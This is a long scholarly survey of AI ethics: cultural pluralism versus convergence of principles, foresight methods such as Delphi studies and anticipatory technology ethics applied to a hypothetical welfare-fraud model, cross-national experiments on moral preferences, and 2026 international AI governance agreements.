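An incompletely theorised agreement, an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, requires less, because the parties can leave their deeper theories unstated. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in 2021. They addressed a division among researchers rather than cultures, between those who worry mainly about harms from existing systems and those who worry mainly about more powerful future ones. They suggested that the two groups could support some of the same policies without resolving their dispute.

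| Position | What the parties share | What they may disagree about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ess's pluralism | a norm | what it means and requires | Two countries protect privacy, one through individual consent and the other through household consent |
| Overlapping consensus | norms that each party can justify from its own beliefs | the justification | Both require independent review of fraud models, one to protect rights and the other to preserve social harmony |
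| Incompletely theorised agreement | a decision or a specific rule | the underlying theory, which they need not state | Both reject one fraud model, and neither gives a general account of why |

Ess considers Rawls's approach too weak. He associates it with groups that merely tolerate one another. He also cites a warning that people who expect every reasonable person to share their common ground may come to despise those who don't. The first criticism is not quite fair to Rawls, who distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides.

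Wong has raised a different objection, that norms without their justifications may become too thin to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it, provided each has real moral reasons for doing so. This seems right about whether a norm will survive, since it does not depend on any one tradition, but it is less convincing about how the norm will apply to new cases. Suppose the two countries in the table that require independent review both examine a model that is accurate but very intrusive. A board that values review because it protects rights may block the model, while a board that values it for the sake of harmony may allow it. People use the reasons for a rule to interpret it, so boards that disagree about those reasons can reach different decisions under the same rule.

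### Cooperation without full agreement

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think governments can cooperate on AI without first settling such matters. In a paper that grew out of a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, they argue that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between these regions comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. For example, Western commentators often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and local corruption. Language adds to the problem, because Chinese researchers usually read English but few English-speaking researchers read Chinese.

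They also argue that only some uses of AI need common rules. Automated weapons need them because each country may gain an advantage from such weapons while making war more likely for everyone. Systems that companies develop in one region and sell in another need common rules too. Regional standards may be better in healthcare, where cultures may weigh the same harms and benefits differently.

They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as evidence that agreement on practice does not require agreement on fundamentals. It is a poor example, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The protection of the ozone layer, which they mention elsewhere, is more encouraging. An international network of scientists helped governments coordinate their policies, and the governments then carried them out.

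Coeckelbergh (2025) is less hopeful and thinks the main obstacles are now political. Dialogue between cultures requires participants who are willing to be changed by it, and governments that see AI as an arms race have little reason to take that risk. If moral argument fails, Coeckelbergh suggests appealing to self-interest, as Thomas Hobbes did. States would not need shared ethics to accept a few minimal rules, because unrestrained competition would leave all of them worse off.

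### Culture as an excuse

Universalists worry that governments can use respect for cultural difference to escape criticism. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, describes two ways they can do this. A government can claim that its culture has no tradition of a value such as privacy, or that its culture has a competing value, such as approval of state intervention. Either claim lets it present surveillance as local custom.

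The Eubios Ethics Institute's *Bangkok Declaration on the Social, Legal and Ethical Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out of a bioethics conference in Thailand, shows how close legitimate adaptation to local values can be to abuse. It says that building such values into AI systems can increase public trust, and its examples for Thailand are Buddhist principles, respect for the monarchy and avoiding politically and religiously sensitive topics. But Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, so a chatbot that avoids the subject may reflect fear as much as custom. The declaration also warns that people could use similar tools to suppress dissent "under the guise of maintaining harmony".

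A government's account of its culture may also differ from what people in that culture do. Ess cites research by Deborah Wheeler from the early 2000s on young people in Kuwait, where custom discouraged unmarried men and women from talking without a chaperone. These young people talked extensively in chatrooms, where they had privacy, and some chose their own spouses as a result. An official who said that Kuwaitis did not value individual privacy would have been wrong about them.

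Ess offers two replies to the charge that pluralism can justify clear evils. The first is that people can misuse any moral doctrine, and that good practical judgment includes recognising and correcting mistakes. This is weak protection when the officials who benefit from a mistake are also the ones judging it. His second reply, that people must sometimes take a stand, is better. He starts from human freedom, from which he derives rights to privacy, free expression and disobedience, and pluralism becomes only one tool among several. This reply works because Ess concedes part of the universalist's case, that some standards hold whatever the local interpretation.

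Many pluralists accept a minimum of this kind. *Glocalization of bioethics* describes a model in which research ethics boards from different countries may negotiate over values but may not go below a threshold based on human rights. It is hard to decide what belongs in the minimum. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing seldom defend themselves by appealing to culture. Culture matters more for other rights, though disputes over those are often about which right has priority. Most disputes about AI concern privacy, speech and equal treatment, where appeals to culture are most likely to succeed.

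Wong argues that a human rights approach to AI needs cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons, since it is incomplete without an account of the role of culture and may not apply straightforwardly outside the West.

### Whether pluralism and convergence conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between pluralism and convergence disappears when we specify whether the agreement is about values or practices. The philosopher James Rachels compared one people who ate their dead with another who cremated them. As *Glocalization of bioethics* notes, both meant to show respect for the dead. Both could keep their own practice while sharing that value. Ess wants much the same for AI, with shared norms and different rules. His recommendation is close to Faveri and Bhasin's "divergence within convergence", which sceptics could cite as a failure to agree.

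Gwagwa and colleagues also accept universal principles and present ubuntu as a guide to applying them. Supporters of an overlapping consensus can go further and welcome common rules, as long as each culture has its own reasons for them. All of them would oppose convergence under pressure, in which poorer countries adopt a list of principles because donors or trading partners expect it.

Ugar develops his principles from African thought but intends them to guide data-driven companies everywhere, in place of an approach based mainly on consent and individual rights. Unlike Ess's pluralism, his proposal is a rival to the current lists, because it would be a new candidate for a single global ethics.

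Pluralism and convergence compete when one system has to serve people under incompatible rules. Suppose a company trains a fraud model on claims from Germany, where each person must agree to the use of her records, and from a country where the household decides. If the company followed each country's rule for that country's records and then used the model in both, German officials would be scoring claimants with a system built partly on the records of people who had personally refused, even if their households had agreed. The officials could accept the other country's rule, or they could insist on their own and exclude those records, which would impose individual consent on the company's dealings abroad.

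## The view that structured foresight can turn principles into decisions

Advocates of ethical foresight think much of the debate about principles is too far removed from actual systems. Two officials can disagree for years about what fairness means, but they may well agree about a planned model once an analyst tells them it will cut off honest claimants' payments while staff investigate. On this view, a principle helps with a decision only after somebody has worked out how people are likely to use a technology and what will happen as a result.

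Brey (2012) gives the most developed version of this view in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*. He argues that ethical issues become more specific as analysts fill in who will use a product, for what purpose and in what kind of institution. To apply a principle to such a description, analysts state the real-world conditions under which people would enjoy or lose the value in question. Brey's example is information privacy, which he describes as the right to control access to information about oneself. An analyst can check whether a planned system would give claimants that control without first settling what privacy means in every culture. This is the translation work that Mittelstadt found missing, done using facts from a forecast.

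Brey also considers a more cautious approach, in which ethicists discuss only the features that nearly every version of a technology will share. When engineers were developing nuclear power, for example, people already knew that any reactor would leave radioactive waste. This approach needs little forecasting, but it misses every issue that depends on a particular product or use. Brey therefore prefers to forecast, and accepts that some forecasts will be wrong.

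### Scanning, expert panels and markets

Floridi and Strait reviewed the most commonly cited methods of ethical foresight in 2018 and sorted them into six groups.

| Method | Where the information comes from | What analysts produce |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi studies and prediction markets | experts or traders | one shared forecast |
| Technology assessment | experts, the public or both | advice to policymakers, or changes during design |
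| Ethical technology assessment | repeated conversations with developers | a running list of concerns |
| Techno-moral scenarios | past moral controversies | a story in which technology and morality change together |
| ETICA | published literature | ranked issues and advice to governments |
| Anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) | engineers, existing forecasts, expert panels | issues at three levels, ranked |

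Horizon scanning finds technologies to assess by systematically searching research papers, patents, company announcements and news for early signs of change. TechEthos, a project that the European Union funded from 2021 to 2023, used it to choose what to study (Bhalla, Cannizzaro and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancement of Ethical Frameworks and Outline of Detailed Ethics Framework*). It chose climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Principles already matter at this stage because the project was looking for technologies with large social and ethical effects, and it needed some idea of what counts as an ethical effect to find them.

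A Delphi study is a structured way of questioning experts, which planners in business and government have used for about 70 years. A facilitator recruits people with different kinds of knowledge. For the welfare fraud system, these might be a statistician, a former caseworker, a welfare lawyer and an adviser who helps claimants. The experts separately answer the same questions, such as how likely it is that staff will soon accept nearly every flag without checking it. The facilitator removes the names, summarises the answers and reasons, and sends the summary to everyone. Each expert then answers again, and the rounds continue until the group has narrowed down the likely outcomes.

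Suppose the first estimates range from 10 to 90 per cent. After the caseworker explains that staff have about ten minutes for each file, which the statistician did not know, the second estimates range from 50 to 80 per cent. Because the answers are anonymous, the statistician can change her mind without embarrassment and nobody has to defer to the most senior expert. The facilitator can also preserve disagreement by turning the main themes into several scenarios, as Tapio suggested in 2003.

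Floridi and Strait warn that the Delphi method works badly if the experts understand the technology in fundamentally different ways, and that companies dislike showing outsiders an unreleased product. A Delphi study also has no built-in list of principles. Principles come up when the facilitator asks about them or the experts think them worth mentioning, so which ones are considered depends largely on the choice of experts, where other methods use a checklist.

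In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to forecast the ethical effects of a technology. One obstacle is that somebody must be able to settle the bet. Traders could bet on whether a court will rule against the fraud system within two years, but not on whether it should, because no event would settle that question.

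### Conversations with developers

Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006. They distrusted predictions about the far future, so they wanted ethicists to keep talking to a technology's developers from early research until well after its launch, and to use each round of concerns to improve the next version. Nine issues guide the conversations:

1. how information spreads and how people use it
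2. control, influence and power
3. patterns of social contact
4. privacy
5. sustainability
6. human reproduction
7. gender, minorities and justice
8. international relations
9. effects on human values

Palm and Hansson compiled this list themselves, and it serves only to prompt the search. They recommend using several moral theories to judge what the search turns up. If the developers mention that the fraud model reads bank statements, a utilitarian would compare the fraud it prevents with the distress it causes. Someone who starts from duties would ask whether the agency has any right to read the statements. The assessor reports both answers, because part of the aim is to find where people disagree.

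Brey thinks the list is too short because it omits autonomy, dignity and informed consent. He also thinks Palm and Hansson say too little about what to ask developers or how to analyse the answers. Floridi and Strait are more concerned about who takes part. Palm and Hansson want to hear from people outside the company but give no practical way of reaching them, so an assessor may never learn of a problem that any claimant could have pointed out.

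### Scenarios in which morality changes

An assessor who works from a fixed list judges tomorrow's technology by today's morality. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding argued in 2010 that this can mislead, because a technology may change the standards by which people judge it. They used scenarios, which are stories about how a technology might develop and how society might take it up. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, describe such stories as a way to identify risks and benefits early and plan for them. Boenink and her co-authors added moral change to the plot, and their method has three steps:

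1. Describe the technology, along with the moral beliefs, practices and rules that currently surround it.
2. Generate likely controversies from a catalogue of arguments that people have used about earlier technologies. The analyst starts with what the technology's supporters promise, then adds the objections and the replies.
3. Judge which resolution of each controversy is most plausible, and continue the story from there.

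Their own scenario followed medical experiments on people in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. For the fraud system, a scenario might begin with claimants objecting to the use of their bank records. The agency replies that the records will clear most people quickly, and parliament allows their use subject to an annual audit. Ten years later, caseworkers suspect anyone who refuses access, and few claimants still consider their bank statements private.

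Boenink and her co-authors distinguish three levels of moral change. Local disputes change often, institutional norms such as informed consent change less often, and abstract principles change very slowly. Floridi and Strait think analysts can forecast local changes most reliably, because fewer unknowns affect them. That counts against long scenarios like the one about bank records, which are interesting mainly for their later and larger changes.

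The method uses a catalogue of arguments about rights, harms, fair distribution and the good life as its prompt. The arguments come from past public debates, so no philosopher or government chose them. But the last step has no standard, because the analyst asks which outcome is plausible, not which would be right. Brey regards this as the method's main limitation. The public may overlook a serious problem in software that few people understand, or argue over a supposed problem that rests on a mistake. The bank records scenario also ends in general acceptance, which an agency could easily mistake for a justification.

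### Searching the literature

ETICA, another project funded by the European Union, set out to give policymakers an overview of the ethical issues in information technology over the following 10 to 15 years. Its researchers used public and academic texts to identify 11 emerging technologies, including AI, robotics and cloud computing. They then searched the literature for issues connected with each, partly by measuring which ethical terms tended to appear alongside it, and recorded the results in a table of technologies and issues. In the second stage, they examined the issues from the perspectives of law, gender, institutional ethics and technology assessment, and ranked them. In the third stage, they wrote recommendations for governments.

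Most of the values in the search came from an existing list for ethical evaluation in Europe, while the four perspectives supplied the standards for the ranking. The method therefore uses principles in both the search and the ranking, but it depends heavily on existing writing. The AI issues that Bhalla and colleagues reproduce are a gap in responsibility, the moral worth of machines, the replacement of humans, privacy, surveillance and the digital divide. They do not include discrimination, although justice and fairness came second in Jobin and colleagues' 2019 count.

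Brey objects that many of the texts ETICA relied on used no recognised method for studying the future, and that adding up predictions is no substitute for checking them. Floridi and Strait find some of the recommendations too general to act on, such as the advice to realise that ethical issues depend on context.

### The three levels of anticipatory technology ethics

Brey designed anticipatory technology ethics, or ATE, after comparing these three methods. Its main feature is that analysts examine a subject at three levels:

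- The technology is a collection of related techniques, such as nuclear technology or machine learning.
- An artefact is a product or procedure that people develop from the technology, such as a reactor or a scoring program.
- An application is a particular way of using or configuring an artefact, for a given purpose and in a given setting.

A technology or artefact can raise an ethical issue because of what it is, because nearly every use of it has the same consequence, or because some possible use is so dangerous that people should ask whether to develop the technology or artefact at all. At the application level, analysts consider the intended purpose, side effects for users, and the rights and interests of people who are affected but do not use the product. With a fraud model, for example, caseworkers are the users and claimants are among the other people affected.

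Brey thinks engineers alone can describe the technology well enough. For the artefact and application levels, he recommends that analysts start with existing forecasts and then consult a wider range of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketers. Even science fiction may suggest possibilities, if someone checks whether they are feasible.

Analysis then has two stages. In the identification stage, analysts use the checklist described earlier to find ethical issues at each level. In the evaluation stage, they assess how important each issue is, how likely it is to arise, and which other values it conflicts with. Principles therefore work as prompts in the first stage and as standards in the second. Brey intended his checklist to contain values that are widely accepted in society and in ethics. Its several dozen entries fall under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice,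 and well-being and the common good. He acknowledges that any checklist is incomplete, since few would include rights for robots, for example, and recommends also reading the ethical literature and asking the people affected.

Later work expanded ATE into a seven-step procedure for SIENNA, a European project on AI and robotics, human enhancement and human genomics. Brey, King and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, set out the steps:

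1. Decide the subject, aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Divide the subject into the three levels.
3. Describe it at each level, including its likely development.
4. Identify its possible impacts and the people they would affect.
5. Identify the ethical issues.
6. Analyse the issues and how they conflict.
7. Reach a judgement and make recommendations.

They match foresight techniques to particular steps. Horizon scanning, which they call environmental scanning, helps with the first two steps. Roadmaps, which set out when developments might arrive, help with the next three. Step five uses Brey's checklist again, along with literature searches and consultations with ethicists.

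Step seven is optional, which weakens the claim that foresight turns principles into decisions. A SIENNA team can finish its work with a careful account of how privacy conflicts with preventing fraud, without saying which should take priority. Brey and colleagues describe the method as neutral between moral theories. This neutrality makes the method easier for people with different views to use, but it also means the method cannot settle such conflicts.

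### The welfare-fraud system at three levels

Suppose the welfare agency applies ATE before launch. As in the earlier example of two nationalities, 500 of its 20,000 claims a year are fraudulent, and the model would flag 500 claims, 300 of them correctly.

At the technology level, the analysts consider machine learning in general. Brey and colleagues give biased training data as a typical issue for AI, and the analysts look for it because the checklist includes equal treatment. They find that the agency's northern and southern districts each had 10,000 claims and 250 frauds, but that staff had investigated random samples of 2,000 claims in the north and only 400 in the south, finding 50 frauds and 10 frauds respectively. If the developers treat every uninvestigated claim as honest, recorded fraud is 0.5 per cent in the north and 0.1 per cent in the south. The model would learn that northerners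 are five times as likely as southerners to cheat, although the true rates are equal. The design change is to train the model on a random sample of the same size from each district, with every sampled claim investigated.

The artefact is the scoring program. It combines each claimant's tax, bank and benefit records in a single file that any caseworker can open. For the entry on information privacy, the analysts apply Brey's condition that people can control access to their information. Claimants would have no such control however the agency used the program, so the problem belongs to the artefact. The developers could have the program calculate the score without storing the combined file, and show caseworkers only the score and the main reasons for it. Far fewer people could then read claimants' records, though claimants still would not have full control.

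The application is the agency's plan to suspend payments for six weeks whenever the model flags a claim. Using the entries on harm, the analysts ask what happens to the 200 honest people among the 500 flagged. Some have no savings and would miss their rent. The design change is to keep paying until a caseworker finds evidence of fraud. The same program would not create this risk if the agency used it to find people claiming less than the law allows, which is why Brey separates applications from artefacts.

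The evaluation stage is harder. If the random sample contains 400 claims from each district, investigators will visit about 780 honest people, nearly four times as many as the model would wrongly flag in a year. Equal treatment therefore conflicts with avoiding harm. The third change eases the conflict, because an investigation does less damage when payments continue. But at 100 euros a week for six weeks, the agency would avoid withholding 120,000 euros from the 200 honest claimants by paying 180,000 euros to the 300 dishonest ones, which it would then have to try to recover. ATE has helped the analysts set out this choice clearly, but the checklist does not rank its entries, so the head of the agency still has to decide how much public money to risk for each honest claimant.

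### The same step with another list

Brey allows analysts to replace his checklist with one that suits their purpose. To see how much the list matters, suppose a second team repeats the identification stage at the application level with the same description of the fraud system, but uses Palm and Hansson's nine issues as its checklist.

Under the third issue, patterns of social contact, the team asks how the system might affect relationships. The team learns that the model raises a claimant's score when somebody else at the same address has been overpaid. Claimants who hear of this may refuse to take in a relative or friend who needs somewhere to stay, so the team changes the design to stop using shared addresses. Brey's checklist mentions friendship, but as one of ten goods in a single entry, and a busy team could easily miss it. However, the nine issues do not include physical or financial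 harm, so the second team may never ask about missed rent.

A third team might use the ethical matrix, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as a tool from food and agriculture. Analysts apply its three principles, well-being, autonomy and fairness, separately to each group that a technology affects. When applying autonomy to caseworkers, this team would ask whether they can overrule a score.

| Possible finding | Brey's checklist | Palm and Hansson's issues | Ethical matrix |
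|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants miss their rent | yes, under harm | no clear entry | yes, claimants' well-being |
| People stop taking in relatives | easy to miss | yes, social contact | only if relatives are one of the groups |
| Caseworkers cannot overrule a score | possibly, under autonomy | yes, control and power | yes, caseworkers' autonomy |

A thorough team could find all three problems using any of the lists, and most people would probably want to fix them. The choice of list mainly affects which problems a team with limited time will notice. This difference is milder than the conflict between two readings of fairness, because teams using different lists could combine their findings. The lists would matter more in the evaluation stage if one of them ranked saving public money above protecting claimants.

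Floridi and Strait conclude that no foresight method can determine which ethical framework to use. They suggest that analysts apply several, or adopt a regional standard such as the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. A regional standard would make assessments easier to compare within Europe, but a company that sells the same product on several continents would still have to choose which standard to use.

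### What the methods' own authors find missing

The TechEthos researchers started with ATE but found that it did not fully suit their work. *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) lists four gaps and a remedy for each.

| What they found lacking in ATE | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| foresight as an essential part of the method | stories about the future, including those that ordinary people tell |
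| people other than experts | attention to uncertainty instead of likelihood, and close study of the people involved |
| a clear time horizon | accepting that some moral assumptions stay hidden, and using stories to bring them out |
| possible benefits | including them |

The first and last criticisms are slightly unfair to Brey, who devoted much of his paper to forecasting and whose checklist includes happiness, knowledge and support for democracy. The second is fair, since his panels consist of experts. The remedy for the third gap does not address it, because looking for hidden assumptions does not help a team decide whether to look five years ahead or fifty. Bhalla and colleagues report that scenario workshops in the same project addressed it more directly by considering a period of 20 years.

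Umbrello and colleagues also revise the three levels. They start with a family of technologies that share a goal, such as climate engineering, then move down to single technologies, techniques, applications and use cases. They replace likely futures with plausible ones, meaning futures that are internally consistent, because a claim about likelihood always depends on who is making it and why. Their revised analysis has six steps:

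1. Describe the technology and its uses.
2. Examine the philosophical questions behind it.
3. Identify the relevant values and principles.
4. Study the stories people tell about it, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer".
5. Spend time with the people who make it or have a stake in it.
6. Write questions for its designers.

In this version, the team chooses principles third, after the description and the philosophy, and does not take them from a standard checklist. The search therefore depends less on one philosopher's list and more on the team. The procedure also ends with questions. One of their examples is whether a virtual reality system accounts for how it may change its users' behaviour. The equivalent for the fraud system might be "Who gains if caseworkers stop questioning the scores?" A good question can lead to a better design, but the developers still have to answer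 it, and somebody has to decide whether the answer is acceptable.

Ignoring likelihood also has a drawback, because if the agency can afford only two of the three design changes, it needs some idea of which harm is most probable. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, instead recommend that participants rate effects for plausibility, probability and severity, perhaps in anonymous rounds like those of a Delphi study.

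Bhalla and colleagues combine the revised ATE with stakeholder consultation and techniques from futures research. Two of their additions are particularly useful. The first is to check at set times whether developers changed anything as a result. The second is to consider the harm of not using a technology, which a team that looked only for the technology's faults would miss. If the agency dropped its model and investigated 500 claims at random, it would visit about 488 honest people and catch 12 or 13 frauds, whereas with the model it would visit 200 honest people and catch 300 frauds.

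Other weaknesses concern the organisations that would have to use the methods. Floridi and Strait note that most methods do not specify who in a company should do the work, and that they treat a product the same way whoever makes it. A dating service from Facebook, for example, raises questions about the other data Facebook holds that the same service from a small firm would not. They also cite Katie Shilton's finding that design teams usually need a prototype before they can begin an ethical assessment, by which time they have already built some values into the product. This is a problem for methods whose main supposed advantage is that they are used early.

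The greatest obstacle may be the resources these methods require. Diefenbach and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for anticipating the harmful effects of technology and rated about two in five, including ATE, ethical technology assessment, ETICA and Delphi studies, as demanding a lot of time, money or expertise. They rated techno-moral scenarios as moderately demanding. In *The Future Ripples Method*, Epp (2022) similarly expects a Delphi study to be too burdensome for most design teams and notes that building scenarios typically takes months. The TechEthos remedies would add to the burden, because interviews, workshops and fieldwork take time.

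Diefenbach and colleagues classified the methods without testing them, so their review cannot show whether those that take more resources find more. Umbrello and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of their revised method to future work. There is also little evidence about methods that take fewer resources. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, a review of 32 cases in which designers used imagined futures, reports little systematic knowledge of how such exercises encourage ethical thinking. Whether any of these methods predicts real harms is a separate question.

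Diefenbach and colleagues respond to the problem of cost with a lighter method called Cassandra. Participants use cards and a coloured diagram to collect bad outcomes and rate how severe and how probable they are. The method deliberately focuses on bad outcomes because teams that believe in a product tend to overlook its risks. TechEthos wanted more attention to benefits, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to build a system, but Cassandra's focus suits a team trying to make a system safer.

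The case for lighter methods is that a quick assessment may be better than none, which is partly true for the welfare agency. A few caseworkers with a set of cards could probably work out in an afternoon that honest people would miss their rent. They would be much less likely to discover that past investigations had distorted the training data, because that requires going through the records.

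## Whether people and governments that share principles decide alike

A welfare agency that has identified the risks of its fraud-detection model still has to decide whether to launch it, as does every other agency considering buying the same model. If people share the main principles, most of those agencies should reach the same verdict. Sceptics and pluralists expect the verdicts to differ. Researchers have tested experimentally how individuals in different countries choose, but the evidence about governments comes mostly from what they sign, join and refuse.

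### The Moral Machine

For the largest of these experiments, MIT researchers launched an online game in 2016 called the Moral Machine. In it, a driverless car's brakes fail and the player decides who dies. For example, the car might kill two elderly pedestrians if it keeps going, or its own passengers if it swerves into a barrier. The game varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

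Players strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players each into three clusters, based on how similarly their players chose. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combined Latin America with France and some places with French ties. The clusters differed mainly in how strong these preferences were, and much less in their direction. Eastern players had a weaker preference for sparing the young, and Southern players had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

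The game's design limits the conclusions it can support. Players volunteered, and most of those who gave their details were young men, so Kenyan and Canadian players may have been more alike than Kenyans and Canadians in general. Players also had to choose which group would die, with no option to treat the groups equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered that option, most people took it for characteristics such as age and sex. The forced choice therefore probably produced some of the apparent agreement about saving the young. The game also specified who would die, which a real car could seldom predict with certainty.

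In a later study, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In every country, more people approved of diverting a trolley onto one man than of pushing a man in front of it, but the share who approved varied a good deal between countries. People in different countries thus ranked the cases alike but disagreed about which sacrifices were acceptable, and a rule has to specify which ones are.

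A country's rules may also contradict its people's choices. Germany was in the cluster that clearly preferred to spare the young, but the German government's ethics commission on automated driving had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age or sex. Even a perfectly accurate survey of Germans would therefore have been a poor way to predict the rule.

### Choosing between principles in four countries

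The 2025 experiment in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* is closer to the published lists, because participants chose between the principles themselves. The 829 participants came from the United States (246), Germany (228), China (205) and Australia (150). Each imagined AI being used in a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a course of study. They then chose 11 times between two AI systems, each described by four principles drawn at random from the eleven in Jobin and colleagues' count. This method makes people give up some principles to get others, whereas a questionnaire lets them tick all eleven.

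A statistical model turned the choices into a weight, β, for each principle, with solidarity set at zero. If two systems are the same except that one offers principle *a* and the other offers principle *b*, the model gives the probability that a person picks the first as:

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta_a}}{e^{\beta_a}+e^{\beta_b}}$$

Privacy had the highest weight, 0.226, so participants would pick a system offering privacy over one offering solidarity about 56 per cent of the time. Justice and fairness came second, and transparency third. Sustainability did no better than solidarity, within the margin of error. The formula gives these figures when applied to the weights for individual countries.

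| Chance of choosing this principle over solidarity | All participants | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 56% | 56% | 60% | 52% |
| Justice and fairness | 54% | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| Transparency | 54% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Non-maleficence | 54% | 55% | 60% | 51% |

American participants differed significantly from the average only in giving more weight to trust. The effects are small everywhere, with scores close to the 50 per cent that a principle would get if it made no difference.

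The situation mattered about as much as the country. Participants gave non-maleficence 0.150 more weight when they imagined a medical diagnosis and 0.093 less when they imagined a loan application, where justice and fairness came first. The 0.243 difference between the two situations is larger than the 0.157 by which Chinese participants fell below the average on the same principle. On this evidence, an official who buys software for hospitals and one who buys it for benefit payments could disagree more about the importance of non-maleficence than the average German and the average American do.

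Chinese participants gave significantly less weight to privacy and non-maleficence, and somewhat less to justice, trust, responsibility and freedom. This may not mean that people in China care less about these principles, because other differences in the study could have contributed. The study recruited the Chinese participants through a different survey company from everyone else, and they were younger than the Americans, with an average age of 32.5 against 42. The translation may also have mattered. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence, 无恶意, means "without malice", whereas the German heading means "no harm". The points listed under the heading were the same in both languages, but a participant who skimmed them might reasonably have thought that a promise not to be malicious was worth little.

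Another possibility is that the Chinese participants chose less carefully. In a model of this kind, random clicking pushes every weight towards zero, just as indifference does. The study found differences between countries, but its test could not separate noisier choices from different preferences, and a more complex model meant to address this fitted the data worse. Still, noise should shrink all the weights in roughly the same proportion. In China, the weight for privacy was about a third of its overall value, while the weights for justice and transparency were more than half of theirs. So some of the difference in priorities is probably real.

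The study also sorted participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47 per cent, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. The published estimates imply that about 64 per cent of the Chinese participants belonged to this group, compared with 35 per cent of the Australians. The study suggests that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about each principle, but boredom could equally explain their choices.

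Participants in the experiment did not have to judge a system's actual behaviour. Those who chose the system "designed to be fair in operation" did not have to say whether that meant equally reliable flags or equal risk for honest people. The results therefore concern how much weight people give to principles, which is only one of the things that determine a decision. People may also act differently when the choice is real, as many who say they value privacy do on social media.

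### What governments signed in 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which ended with the New Delhi Declaration, a text that almost anyone could sign. It had 91 endorsements within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). At the same event India chose a much smaller group of partners for hardware by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*.

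Pax Silica's summit in Washington in June led to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, signed by the United States and 34 other countries. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research, private investment and the export of AI technology to partner countries. It names entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as shared values. It does not mention privacy, transparency, safety or human rights, and the word "fair" appears only in "fair competition".

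The United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

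- AI has great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

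The four areas of convergence include no bans, and a welfare agency could not use them to decide what to do with its fraud model. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups had called for bans or moratoria on uses including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring that leads to adverse treatment. Depending on how a government defined it, social scoring might include some systems that rate benefit claimants.

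Priorities differed in the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The split was therefore not simply between the West and everyone else. The rankings also don't show what any group opposes. A ministry may, for example, want trained inspectors first so that it can make AI safe.

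Ten days later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Eight more had signed by the end of July. Citing a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that there were 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya, Iran, Cuba and Serbia among the early members. The organisation promises "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI and respect for national sovereignty, and its first priority is capacity-building. Apart from the reference to sovereignty, much of this language would fit easily into the OECD's principles.

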